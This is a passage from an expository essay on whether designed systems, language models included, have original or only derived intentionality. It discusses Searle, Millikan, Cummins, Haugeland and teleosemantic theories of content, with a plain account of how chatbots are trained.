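# Borrowed and original content in designed systems, from Searle, Millikan and Dretske to language models

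## Content, function and where each comes from

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and a road sign is about the road ahead, but a pebble is not about anything. The term, which Franz Brentano brought back into philosophy in 1874, does not refer to doing something on purpose. The content of a state or sentence is what it is about and how it represents that thing as being. Content is what allows the state or sentence to be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Much of the philosophical work on content concerns thoughts and perceptions, but people also build things that seem to have content, from instruments to computer programs. Philosophers disagree over whether such things can ever have content that does not derive from the people who design, use and interpret them.

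Here are four ordinary cases of error. A car's fuel gauge reads half full when the tank is nearly empty. A frog snaps at a pellet someone has rolled past it. A printed timetable lists a 9.15 train that the company withdrew last month. A chatbot tells a user that Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1869, when the correct year is 1859.

Three questions distinguish these cases: whether a thing has content at all, what that content is, and where it comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls the first the representational status question and the second the content-determination question, and notes that the debate has tended to concentrate on the second.

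The timetable's content is that a train leaves at 9.15, and that content comes from the people who printed it and the people who can read it. The fuel gauge is a harder case. If someone fills the tank with water, the float rises and the needle swings to "full". Whether that reading is false depends on whether the needle's position is about fuel or only about the height of the float. It seems to be about fuel because carmakers and drivers care about fuel.

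Nobody decides what the signals in a frog's brain mean. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin et al., 1959) reported that a frog chooses its food by size and movement alone, so it will starve to death surrounded by food that does not move. When an inedible pellet rolls past, the signal in the frog's brain could mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or only that something small is moving. On the last reading, the signal is correct even if the frog eats the pellet.

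All of these questions are open for the chatbot. A reader knows what its English answer means, but that doesn't settle whether anything in the program is about Darwin, or where any content it has comes from. Philosophers call a thing's intentionality original when the thing does not get it from anyone else, and derived when it is, as Ellis puts it in *Intentionality*, "lent to artifacts".

### Why a correlation cannot be false

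A thing misrepresents when its content does not match the world. Whether a belief is true therefore depends on what it is about as well as on how the world is. The belief that today is sunny is true on a cold, sunny day, though the same weather would make the belief that today is hot false. Many philosophers also treat the capacity to misrepresent as essential to having content, which is why so much of this literature is about mistakes.

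Correlation is the obvious starting point for a theory of content. Smoke goes with fire, and people say that smoke means fire. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished this natural meaning from nonnatural meaning. Spots mean measles naturally, so nobody can say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles" without contradiction. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but this meaning is nonnatural, so one can add that the bus isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake. Smoke means fire in the way that spots mean measles. If a theatre's smoke machine fills the stage and a man in the front row runs for the exit, the error is his, because the smoke did not mean fire on this occasion.

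The crudest theory that builds content out of correlation leaves no room for error, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out to show why. On this theory, a mental state R represents the presence of an F if and only if the presence of an F causes every occurrence of R. Suppose Joan sees a small fox in the dusk and believes that there is a cat. She should be mistaken. But because a fox caused her state, cats are not its only causes, so by the theory it must mean something like "cat or small fox" rather than "cat", and Joan is right. Jerry Fodor pressed this difficulty, known as the disjunction problem, in which the content widens to include the cause of each would-be error.

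Softening "every time" to "usually" doesn't obviously help. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines vervet monkeys that give their eagle alarm so readily that clouds and aeroplanes set off the great majority of calls. (He doesn't claim that real vervets do this.) The habit could make sense, because missing an eagle may be fatal and looking up needlessly does very little harm. The call would then usually occur without an eagle, but Papineau holds that it is still about eagles, because only calls made when an eagle is present benefit the monkeys.

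We therefore still need a standard that a thing can fail to meet, perhaps most of the time, and a function is such a standard. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though nearly all sperm die without doing so. If a gauge has the function of showing the fuel level, which Fred Dretske would call an indicator function, then a reading of half full when the tank is empty fails that standard, however often it happens. The standard implies no praise or blame. In *Biofunctions*, Ruth Millikan says that a normative term, in her sense, marks any measure from which actual cases can depart, and that such terms need not be evaluative.

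Something can fail the standard without being broken. A gauge with a severed wire malfunctions, meaning that it fails because it is itself defective. But a gauge in perfect order will mislead a driver whose tank is full of water, and a frog that snaps at a pellet may have nothing wrong with its eyes. Millikan allows that things can fail to do their jobs "through no abnormality of their own", because the surroundings that helped their ancestors are absent.

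### Two accounts of function

Nearly everyone agrees that the heart's function is to pump blood and that its thumping is a side effect, but there are two main accounts of what makes this so.

One account of function appeals to history. Larry Wright gave an influential version in the 1970s, on which saying that hearts are for pumping says something about why they are there. For Neander (1991), a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Millikan, who coined the term "proper function", applied it more broadly, to tools, words, customs and animal signals as well as organs. Roughly, she holds that an item has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items and some effect of those items helps explain why the copying continued. She also requires that the line survived because items with the trait produced the effect and items without it did not, since otherwise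 each stage of any repeating cycle would qualify. On these accounts, a stopped heart still has the function of pumping, and a deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing. The relevant history may have to be recent, since penguins' flippers descend from limbs that selection shaped for flight but are no longer for flying.

The other account appeals to what a part contributes now. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, starts from the way engineers and physiologists explain a complicated capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones. An assembly line can turn out a product because each station can do its own small task and the stations are in the right order. A station's function is its role in that explanation. Similarly, the circulatory system can carry food, oxygen and wastes around the body partly because the heart can pump, so relative to that explanation the heart's function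 is to pump, regardless of where the heart came from.

Cummins saw that his account attributes functions freely. It would let someone explain the circulatory system's capacity to produce its characteristic noise by listing the noise each part makes, and the heart would then function as a throbber. He replies that such an explanation is hardly worth giving, because the parts' capacities are no simpler than the whole's and much the same in kind. In his view, talk of functions becomes more strained and pointless as the organisation of the parts explains less of the whole's capacity.

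Cummins also argued against the appeal to the past. The upright piece of a sundial is there because someone believed it would cast a useful shadow, so citing its function is a way of citing that person's reason. Nobody put hearts into vertebrates for a reason, so Cummins thought that explaining the heart's presence by what it does cites something that played no part in bringing it about. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, take this as a challenge to any historical theory to explain how a thing can be supposed to do something if no one made it for a purpose. Millikan replies that if selection favoured a trait for some effect, then the effect made a difference to whether at least some ancestors survived or reproduced, and so is among the causes of the trait's presence today. Genes are also a cause, but nothing has a single cause. This reply seems enough to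 answer the charge of causal irrelevance, but it does not refute Cummins's own account of function.

The accounts differ most over failure. For Cummins, setting aside appeals to designers and users, a thing whose function is to pump must be able to pump, so a heart that has lost the capacity has lost the function too. Millikan gives the example of cumulus clouds. Their Cummins-style function in the cycle that refills lakes and rivers is to produce rain, yet a cloud that drifts by without raining has not malfunctioned. Some who side with Cummins answer that biology doesn't need a notion of malfunction, and others equate abnormal functioning with what is statistically unusual. Paul Sheldon Davies argues that historical accounts cannot accommodate malfunction either, which Sullivan-Bissett (2016) disputes in *Malfunction defended*.

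Millikan thinks it is pointless to argue over which analysis of function is the correct one. The historical notion helps explain why a thing is there, while Cummins's helps explain how a system works. But she insists that Cummins's notion depends on a choice by whoever analyses the system. A washing machine can clean clothes, rattle the dishes in the cupboard and warm the room. The machine, considered only as a lump of matter, does not determine which of these capacities its parts' functions are relative to.

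### Teleosemantics

Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain content by the functions of the states that carry it, or of the mechanisms that make and use those states. In Papineau's version, a mechanism whose biological purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B. R then represents whatever condition C ensures that B will bring about E. Vervet monkeys in Kenya, for example, have three alarm calls. They respond to one by running into the trees, to another by looking up and to the third by looking down. These are the right responses to a leopard, an eagle and a snake respectively, so the calls represent those animals. A call is false when the animal it represents is not there. The same scheme applies inside a single monkey, to the brain states that pass from its visual system to the systems that control its movements.

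This idea is appealing largely because it does not presuppose content. An English sentence means what it does because speakers connect it with certain thoughts, but if those thoughts got their content from being interpreted by further thoughts, the explanation would never end. Papineau stops the regress by treating interpretation as acting in a suitable way. The theory therefore cannot rely on functions that themselves depend on prior content. A carmaker's intention that the needle should show the fuel level is already about fuel, so a function that rests on that intention cannot explain how anything originally came to be about fuel. Functions that rest on natural selection, or on some similar process, avoid this problem. Many philosophers instead hold that original intentionality is a product of consciousness, a view that Papineau rejects.

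Teleosemanticists also disagree about which content a state has, and their standard example is the frog. Millikan holds that the frog's signal represents frog food, because that is what the signal had to correspond to for the tongue-darting mechanism to feed the frog's ancestors as it did. A pellet therefore produces a false signal. In her later work, Neander asks what selection shaped the frog's visual system to respond to. Since that system cannot detect nourishment, she concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. On her account, the frog represents the pellet correctly, but frogs can still misrepresent. Those with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

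### How a language model is trained

On a historical account of function, what a thing's parts are for depends on how they came to be there, but that history need not involve genes passed down through generations. Papineau has appealed to learning and Dretske to conditioning. Justin Garson has argued that some items in a population lasting longer than others can count as selection, even if nothing is copied. On such an account, whether a chatbot's parts have functions depends on what sort of history it has.

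A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that its makers have trained to continue text. A neural network is a very long calculation. It takes in numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes them through a simple further step. It repeats this through many layers to produce its output, which is also numbers. A large model has many billions of weights. They start out random, and no engineer sets them one by one.

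Training begins with an enormous stock of existing text, which a program cuts into tokens, that is, words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of this text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Since the text already exists, the program can look up the token that did come next and compute an error score, normally the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the network gave it:

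error = −ln *p*

If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, the error is about 0.69; if it gave it one in a hundred, the error is about 4.6. A standard piece of calculus then shows, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. The program moves every weight a very small step in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

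Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its prediction error over a vast number of passages. The network comes to predict "1859" after the title of Darwin's book because that prediction lowered the error on the training passages. Nobody programs in facts about Darwin or rules of grammar. The error score compares the prediction only with the text, so a passage that gives the wrong year pushes the weights towards that year.

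To produce text, the program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again. A model at this stage will continue a question as readily with more questions as with an answer. Developers therefore train it further, usually starting with examples of the kind of conversation they want. After that, people may compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. A second network learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the model's weights to make answers with a high predicted rating more probable. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answers, by comparing a result with the known solution or running the code against tests. The adjustment then favours whatever the model wrote on the way to answers that passed. Both methods train the model on its own attempts and score each answer as a whole.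 The developers have usually fixed the weights by the time a user asks about Darwin, and the conversation doesn't change them.

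## Searle on original and derived intentionality, 1980 to 1995

The American philosopher John Searle thought it natural, but not literally true, to say that an automatic door knows when to open or that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he explained such remarks by calling tools "extensions of our purposes". People build the door to open when someone approaches, and then describe it as though the purpose were its own. He held that an adding machine literally understands "exactly nothing", and that the same is true of a computer running a program. By 1995 he had developed this idea into an account of where content comes from and extended it to functions, including the heart's.

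### Thirsty people, lawns and sentences

Searle's fullest statement of the distinction is in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, quotes the three remarks it rests on. In the first, someone who has drunk nothing all day says "I am thirsty". The speaker really wants a drink, and that desire is about drinking however anyone else interprets it. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, and other philosophers call it original. In the second, someone says that the lawn is thirsty, because nobody has watered it for a week. This is a metaphor for the lawn's capacity to absorb water. Searle calls it as-if intentionality, which is not a kind of intentionality. The third remark is that the French sentence "J'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". This is literally true, but the sentence has its meaning only because French speakers use it that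 way, so its intentionality is derived.

People can describe the same artifact in both derived and as-if terms. A fuel gauge's reading has derived intentionality, since it is about fuel in the way that the French sentence is about thirst. A driver who says that the gauge "wants" us to stop for petrol is speaking as if it had intentionality, as people do when they say the lawn is thirsty.

Searle thought that anyone who treated as-if intentionality as real intentionality would have to attribute minds to everything. Everything follows the laws of nature, so everything behaves with some regularity, and anything regular can be described as if it were following a rule or carrying out a project. Jafarov considers this argument unfair to Daniel Dennett, who rejects Searle's distinction but had foreseen the problem.

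Searle regarded intrinsic intentionality as a biological product of brains, as digestion is of stomachs. He also tied it to consciousness. In his view, your belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is a mental state even when you are not thinking about it, because it could become conscious. The fatty sheath around your nerve fibres also helps you to think, but Searle did not count it as mental because it could never be a conscious thought.

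In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle explains how sounds and marks come to be about things by using the notion of conditions of satisfaction, which are whatever must be the case for a state to be satisfied. The belief that it is raining is satisfied if it is raining, and a desire for a drink is satisfied if the person gets one. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle holds that speech acts get their conditions of satisfaction from those of the corresponding psychological states. A speaker who says "It is raining", and means it, imposes on the sounds the condition that her belief already has. If she says the same words only to test a microphone, she imposes no such condition, so she has not said anything false if the sky is clear.

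### The Chinese room

In 1980 Searle disputed some researchers' claim that a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale literally understood the stories it answered questions about. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, though this wasn't stated in the story. Searle imagines that he is alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. He identifies the incoming symbols by shape alone and uses the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to hand out in response. The people outside call what comes in "stories" and "questions" and what he hands back "answers", and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle is running the program, yet he doesn't understand any Chinese. He answers the objection that the whole system understands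 by saying that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Understanding is more than having content, but Searle draws a conclusion about content too. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. A program consists of rules that pick out symbols only by their shape.
2. A person can follow all of these rules without learning what any of the symbols is about.
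3. So following the rules is not enough to give the symbols content for whoever or whatever follows them.
4. The computer has nothing else that could give its symbols content.
5. So the computer's symbols have no content of their own.
6. Programmers and users do take the symbols to be about things, such as restaurants and hamburgers.
7. So any content the symbols have comes from programmers and users.

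If you type "2 plus 2 equals?", the computer prints "4", but on Searle's view only you and the programmer take the "4" to mean four.

The robot reply, which Searle attributes to researchers at Yale, challenges premise 4. In this reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Its symbols depend on what is in front of the robot and cause the robot to walk about, hammer nails and eat. Searle first points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking is not symbol manipulation alone. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. He still follows rules about the symbols' shapes, and he concludes that the robot has no intentional states.

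This answer shows that the man in the robot doesn't find out what the symbols are about. It is less clear that the symbols are therefore about nothing. If content depends on how a symbol is connected to things in the world, then what the man knows doesn't affect whether the connection through the camera suffices. Similarly, a nerve cell's activity can be about something even though the cell doesn't know what.

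### Design, causal powers and syntax

Searle's argument allows that an artifact could have original intentionality. He says that a man-made machine could obviously think if someone built it with a nervous system sufficiently like ours, and that a different chemistry might work too, as it might in Martians. Lacking a designer does not give a system understanding either. Nobody designed the stomach, and Searle says that under some description it runs any number of programs, yet it understands nothing.

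Searle also says that only something with causal powers equal to the brain's can have intentionality. He means this to be trivial, since brains produce intentionality and anything else that produces it must also have the power to do so. This doesn't settle whether a particular machine has that power. Searle dismisses stones and water pipes, which could in principle be used to build a computer, as "the wrong kind of stuff", but he leaves it to science to find out what the right kind would be.

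The argument therefore rests on the claim that a program has only syntax, which concerns the shapes of symbols, and no semantics, which concerns what they are about. But a machine that runs a program is also a physical object with wiring, a past, and perhaps sensors. Searle's stated question is whether anything could understand *solely* by running the right program. One can agree that nothing could without accepting that every computer's content is borrowed, a conclusion for which Searle needs premise 4. His robot case addresses sensors and limbs, whether or not it succeeds, but it doesn't address history, which Millikan and Papineau use to explain content.

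### Haugeland's semantic engines

Haugeland's *Semantic engines* (1981) also begins with symbols that mean nothing in themselves. He defines a formal system as a game with tokens, a starting position and rules about which moves are allowed. In peg solitaire, the player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg jumped over. Replacing the pegs with marbles, or with helicopters on a large enough board, wouldn't change the game. Algebra is also a formal system, in which the tokens are formulas and a move is writing down a new one. A computer is a formal system that carries out its moves automatically.

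Such tokens can lead what Haugeland calls two lives, as markers in a game and, under an interpretation, as symbols that represent the world outside it. He imagines finding a machine that prints strings of ordinary numerals and signs in what looks like a random order. It uses fifteen different marks, so there are 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, ways to assign the fifteen ordinary meanings to them. The table shows three of the machine's strings under two of these assignments.

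| String printed | Under one code | Under another code |
|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 7 1 ÷ 9 2 x | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| 8 4 - 1 x 5 = | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

Both codes produce what look like equations, but only the second produces true ones. Haugeland argues that this code is not an arbitrary choice, since it lets someone who knows arithmetic predict what the machine will print. If the machine has printed 7 4 0 1, which the code turns into "9 − 6 =", the next mark will be "x", which stands for three.

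For Haugeland, interpreting a system means making sense of its outputs, and outside mathematics that takes more than truth. If you ask for the capital of Illinois, "Chicago" is wrong but makes more sense than "2 + 7 = 9". If a token appears whenever a rabbit runs past, an interpretation on which it reports a flaming giraffe is probably a bad one. Haugeland follows Dennett in calling a machine a semantic engine when its rules ensure that its purely formal moves keep making sense under an interpretation.

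Haugeland's account leaves room for only a little error. A good interpretation can treat an occasional output as false, but constant random falsehood is impossible, because the tokens would then make no sense. A standard based on function allows more error, so most of the alarm calls of Papineau's imagined vervets can be false.

Haugeland anticipates the objection that the machine's meanings are borrowed, like those of smoke signals, and discusses it under the name "original intentionality". He replies that, magic aside, original intentionality must depend on how a thing is built and how it is disposed to behave in its surroundings. A perfect robot, unlike a book, would act on its opinions, defend them and revise them when the evidence went against them, which suggests that they would be its own. Searle agrees that we would credit such a robot with intentionality, but only until we learned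 that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. They disagree about whether the right behaviour helps to give a state its content or is merely evidence of content that no longer counts once we know about the program.

### Computation as relative to an observer

Searle later decided that he had conceded too much by allowing that computers have syntax. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address that he reworked for *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he argued that nothing is a symbol by virtue of its physics alone. For example, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0, but "or" if the assignment is reversed. Searle even said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure. He accepted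 that a stricter definition of computation, requiring the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall, but he thought that someone would still have to treat the states as symbols.

Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, thinks that Searle is right about this but describes it badly. Whether a device is computing depends on whether its designers at some point assigned digits to its electrical states, not on whether anyone is watching it or what anyone now thinks. Preston compares this to money. Whether a piece of paper is currency has an objective answer, and that answer depends on what someone at a central bank has done. This correction helps Searle's case about computers, but it makes computing depend on a device's history. That history can be objective, which matters for his next claim.

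### Functions as relative to an observer

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, distinguishes intrinsic features of the world from those that are relative to observers, including makers and users. A screwdriver's mass and the fact that it is partly wood are intrinsic, but it is a screwdriver only because people made it as one, use it as one or regard it as one. Searle argues that all functions are relative to observers in this way. It is an intrinsic fact that the heart pumps blood and that this helps keep the animal alive, but calling pumping the heart's *function* adds, in his view, the judgment that survival is valuable. If people thought that glorifying God by making thumping noises mattered most, he says, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one.

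If Searle is right, teleosemantics cannot do what its supporters want. A frog's signal would have its function only relative to someone who values the survival of frogs, so its content would depend on that person's values, and valuing something is already a state with content. The frog's signal would be in the same position as the fuel gauge. (Searle himself can still credit animals with original intentionality, since he thinks their brains produce it directly.)

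The defender replies that selection happened whether or not anyone noticed or approved. If everyone started to prize thumping noises tomorrow, people might use the word "function" differently, but pumping would still explain why there are hearts. Preston makes the simpler point that his heart pumps his blood whether or not anyone observes it. Searle can accept that, since he too counts the pumping as intrinsic, so the defender does better to rely on the history of selection.

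Two of Searle's objections to historical definitions of function concern what people ordinarily mean by "function". He says that the heart would still have the function of pumping even if Darwin's theory turned out to be false. He also says that colds exist because they spread germs, but we don't ordinarily say that this is what colds are for. Searle himself reports that Millikan was introducing a technical term and says that nobody could object to that, and teleosemantics needs only the technical notion.

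Searle's remaining objection, which is harder to set aside, is that a history of causes doesn't explain why we speak of better and worse hearts. He argues that either functions are just causes, with "nothing intrinsically functional" about them, or they involve our values. Defenders of the historical account can accept that functions are just causes of a special kind. What past hearts did that led to their reproduction is a norm in Millikan's sense, and a diseased heart falls short of it whatever anyone values. It is still open to dispute whether such a norm is enough for the kind of incorrectness that a false belief has, but Searle's argument doesn't show that it isn't.

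### Screwdrivers and coins

Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, finds Searle's claim that functions are assigned incomplete even for artifacts. Searle says that it is an objective matter whether something is a screwdriver, and that we have no doubts about it because the object's physical features enable it to work as one. But a coin can turn a screw too, and Searle agrees that a coin is not a screwdriver. So neither an object's physical features nor the fact that somebody uses it to turn screws settles whether it is a screwdriver. The designer's intention might settle it, but Kroes asks why that should count for more than the user's or the manufacturer's, and finds no answer in Searle.

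Kroes also worries that assigning a function to an object may be redundant. If being able to drive screws were enough to make something a screwdriver, calling it one would add nothing to a description of its shape and hardness. He thinks malfunction makes people's purposes relevant again. As a screwdriver wears down, it becomes a bad screwdriver and eventually stops being one, and he doubts anyone could say how far it has declined without some idea of what it is supposed to do.

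Searle treats representation as one of the functions people assign, so the gap Kroes found also affects derived content. Suppose a driver fills her tank with water and uses the gauge to see how much is left. Searle can say the needle's content comes from people, but he has not said whether its reading now correctly represents the amount of water or misrepresents the amount of fuel.

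## Millikan's derived proper functions, 1984

Searle said that people give a fuel gauge its function, but he did not say which people or what they have to do. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984) contains a theory of how a maker's purpose becomes the function of the thing made. The theory starts with organs and animal behaviour.

A heart is a copy of earlier hearts and has its function because of what they did. Millikan calls this a direct proper function. But some things that seem to have functions, such as the first can opener or a belief that nobody has held before, are not copies of anything. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, therefore gives a second way for a thing to have a function. A device that already has the function may produce the thing as its means of performing that function, and the product then has a derived proper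 function. To explain how a product can inherit a function, Millikan first needs the idea of a function that consists in producing a relation.

### Relational and adapted functions

Her example is the mechanism that rearranges the pigments in a chameleon's skin. It turns the skin brown on a brown branch and green on a leaf. (Roloff points out in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that real chameleons may also change colour to signal to one another, but the example assumes that the colour is camouflage.) When such mechanisms helped earlier chameleons survive, they did so by matching the skin to whatever the animal was sitting on, so the mechanism's function is to produce that match rather than any particular colour. This is a relational proper function, and it is also a direct one because past matches help explain why chameleons still have the mechanism.

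When the chameleon sits on a brown branch, the mechanism is supposed to turn its skin brown. Millikan calls this an adapted proper function, and she calls the branch the adaptor. The mechanism has this function only while the chameleon is on something brown. An adapted function can also be new. If the chameleon climbs onto something of a shade that no chameleon has ever sat on, the mechanism is supposed to produce that shade for the first time.

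In *Biofunctions*, Millikan warns against treating this as an extra function that arises from nowhere. An adding machine may print 237 one time and 257,000 the next, but both times it is giving the sum of the numbers entered. A list of what it is supposed to print in each case, such as 10 for 7 and 3, would leave out how the machine works. (If the machine looked up every answer in a stored table, she adds, there would be no general principle to leave out.) Her rule is to describe a function in the most general terms that explain how the thing performs it, so "turn brown" is just "match the background" applied to a brown branch.

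### What a product inherits

The mechanism has a further function beyond matching the background, which is to keep predators from seeing the chameleon. It does this by means of the colour it produces, so the colour seems to be for hiding the chameleon too. Roloff reconstructs Millikan's definition of a derived proper function in three clauses. Call the producer *m*, its product *m\**, and two functions F1 and F2. The product *m\** has F2 as a derived proper function if and only if:

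1. *m* has both F1 and F2 as proper functions;
2. *m* performs F2 by first performing F1;
3. *m* produced *m\** in a way that at least comes close to the Normal way of performing F1.

In the example, *m* is the pigment mechanism and *m\** is the brown colour. F1 is producing a colour that matches the background, and F2 is keeping predators from seeing the chameleon.

Under the first clause, a product can inherit only functions that its producer already has.

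The second clause limits which of the producer's functions the product inherits. A waterfowl's feathers keep the bird warm and trap air that keeps it afloat, but neither function is a means to the other. Similarly, suppose a bird's beak is for building nests and cracking seeds. The nest may inherit the function of sheltering the young, because the beak serves that end by building the nest, but it doesn't inherit the function of cracking seeds.

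The third clause depends on what Millikan means by "Normal", which she writes with a capital N. A Normal explanation describes how things of a certain type performed their function in the past, when they succeeded. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, illustrates this with the heart. The simplest complete explanation of how hearts have pumped blood mentions their structure, the vessels connected to them and the electrical impulses that stimulate them, but not where the impulses come from. The Normal conditions for a function are those that such an explanation has to mention.

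The Normal conditions for the behaviour by which mice escape from cats are those in which it has actually saved mice. These need not be the average conditions for mice. Millikan imagines that someone throws every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space. The average conditions for mice would then be those of outer space, where Amos would mainly be disposed to explode. Normal conditions are not ideal conditions either, since the ideal world for a mouse has no cats in it.

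A thing can also perform its function by luck when a Normal condition is missing. In Kingsbury's example, a passer-by sees a bright green chameleon on a brown log, takes pity on it and moves it onto some grass. Its skin now hides it, but only because the passer-by helped.

The third clause requires only that the product's history approximate the Normal one "in some undefined degree". Millikan allows this so that defective products can have functions. If a chameleon's pigment mechanism is slightly diseased and turns the skin green on a brown branch, the green colour is still supposed to hide the animal, even though it fails. Similarly, Roloff points out that if only beliefs formed in a fully Normal way counted as beliefs, all beliefs would be true. But the definition doesn't specify how badly production can go wrong before the product has no function at all. Millikan accepts that derived functions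 have borderline cases, which arise when the producer partly fails.

### A dance no bee has danced

A honeybee that has found nectar flies home and dances on the vertical surface of the comb. In this dance, straight up stands for the direction of the sun. The angle between the dance and the vertical matches the angle between the sun and the nectar, as seen from the hive. With directions measured in degrees clockwise from north, the rule is:

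direction of flight = direction of the sun + angle of the dance clockwise from vertical

When the sun is due south, at 180 degrees, a dance 40 degrees clockwise of vertical sends other workers towards 180 + 40 = 220 degrees, roughly south-west. Later in the day, when the sun is at 240 degrees, the same dance would send them towards 280 degrees. To send them to the flowers at 220 degrees, a bee would then have to dance 20 degrees anticlockwise of vertical.

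The mechanism that produces the bee's dance has three functions, and it performs the second and third each by means of the one before. The table, which follows Roloff's analysis, shows what each function is when the sun is at 180 degrees and the nectar is at 220.

| Function of the mechanism, in general terms | What it amounts to in this case | Does the dance inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a dance whose angle corresponds to the direction of the nectar | Produce a dance 40 degrees clockwise of vertical | No, because this is only the making of the dance |
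| Send other workers towards the nectar | Send them towards 220 degrees | Yes |
| Bring in nectar | Bring in nectar | Yes |

If no bee in this lineage has ever danced at exactly this angle before, selection can't have favoured 40-degree dances. But the dance still inherits a function from the mechanism that produced it, which is to send workers towards 220 degrees. Millikan adds that the dance is new only under a narrow description. Whenever the dances of one bee species have worked, they have made workers fly in a direction that depends, by one fixed rule, on the angle of the dance. The function of this dance is that old function applied to an angle of 40 degrees.

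None of this requires the bee to intend or understand anything. Millikan (2014) writes in *Naturalizing Intentionality* that dancing bees apparently don't understand their own dances. They return to the nectar by the same roundabout route they took when they first found it, while the workers that watched the dance then fly straight there.

### From function to content

Something can have a function without having content. A stomach's function is to digest food and a hammer's is to drive nails. Either may fail, but neither is about anything. Franz Brentano thought that only mental things could be related to what doesn't exist, as a false belief is related to a fact that doesn't obtain. Millikan replies that any unfulfilled purpose is like this, including a stomach's. Something more must distinguish the purposes and states that have content.

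For Millikan, a representation stands between a producer and a consumer, two mechanisms that selection or learning has fitted to work together, and it guides the consumer's activity. It must also belong to a range of possible representations that map onto a range of possible conditions in the world. If the dance rotates by ten degrees, the corresponding direction of the nectar rotates by ten degrees too. A hammer meets neither requirement. The chameleon's different colours do correspond to different backgrounds, but the predator did not evolve as a partner that uses them as a guide, so on this theory the colour has a derived function without representing the branch.

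Dances can be paired with directions in countless ways, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer any of them. Kingsbury explains that the right pairing is the one that is part of the explanation of the consumers' past success. Millikan can therefore use the word "mapping" without assuming that anybody has already interpreted the dance. A representation also needn't look like what it represents, as long as differences within one system correspond to differences within the other.

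One of the dance's Normal conditions is what it represents about the world. When workers followed past dances and brought back nectar, they usually succeeded because there was nectar in the direction the rule assigned to the dance. Other Normal conditions included enough oxygen for the workers to fly, but, as Ryder and colleagues point out, the dance does not vary with oxygen. So with the sun at 180 degrees, the 40-degree dance represents nectar at 220 degrees. If a farmer has just mown the field there, the dance is false, even though it is the first of its kind and nothing is wrong with the bee.

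Now suppose the nectar is at 260 degrees, but a defect makes the bee dance at 40 degrees rather than 80. The mechanism that produced the dance was supposed to send the workers to 260. The dance itself, as one of the family of bee dances, is supposed to send them to 220, because the rule matches its angle to that direction. On Millikan's theory, the dance's content follows the rule, so this dance is also false.

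A representation can also have a goal as its content, which is the condition it is supposed to guide its consumer to bring about. The bee dance does both jobs at once, since it represents where the nectar is and directs the workers to go there. Millikan calls such representations "pushmi-pullyu", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. People have beliefs for the first job and desires and intentions for the second.

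### From an intention to a can opener

On Millikan's theory, humans inherit mechanisms for forming desires and intentions because their ancestors' desires and intentions helped bring about what they represented. These mechanisms therefore have the relational function of producing states that help make the world match them. A particular intention derives from these mechanisms the function of bringing about its own fulfilment, so Millikan holds that the functions of explicit intentions coincide with their contents.

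Jerry Fodor questioned this step, asking how Millikan could know that the desire to be rich and famous has the function of making someone rich and famous without first looking at what the desire is a desire for. Kingsbury answers that this is only a difficulty in finding out what the function is. Nobody can observe the evolutionary history of most organs either, so we often have to guess a thing's function from what it does now.

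That seems a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but the desire for something sweet raises a further problem. This desire led our ancestors to eat sugar, which gave them energy, so why isn't it a desire for sugar, or for energy? Kingsbury replies that the content depends on how the desire's consumers, the mechanisms for inference and action, use it. They combine it with beliefs about where there is something sweet, while the digestive system doesn't use it as a representation at all. But the content of those beliefs about sweetness needs the same kind of explanation.

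*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) grants that intentions may have proper functions but denies that this is the only thing that makes them purposeful. If that denial is right, Millikan has described something true of intentions without showing that a person's purposes are nothing more than biological ones.

If we accept the step, the function of an artifact follows from the definition. Imagine an inventor who builds a can opener that works on an entirely new principle:

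1. Selection has given people mechanisms whose function is to form intentions that help to bring about their own fulfilment.
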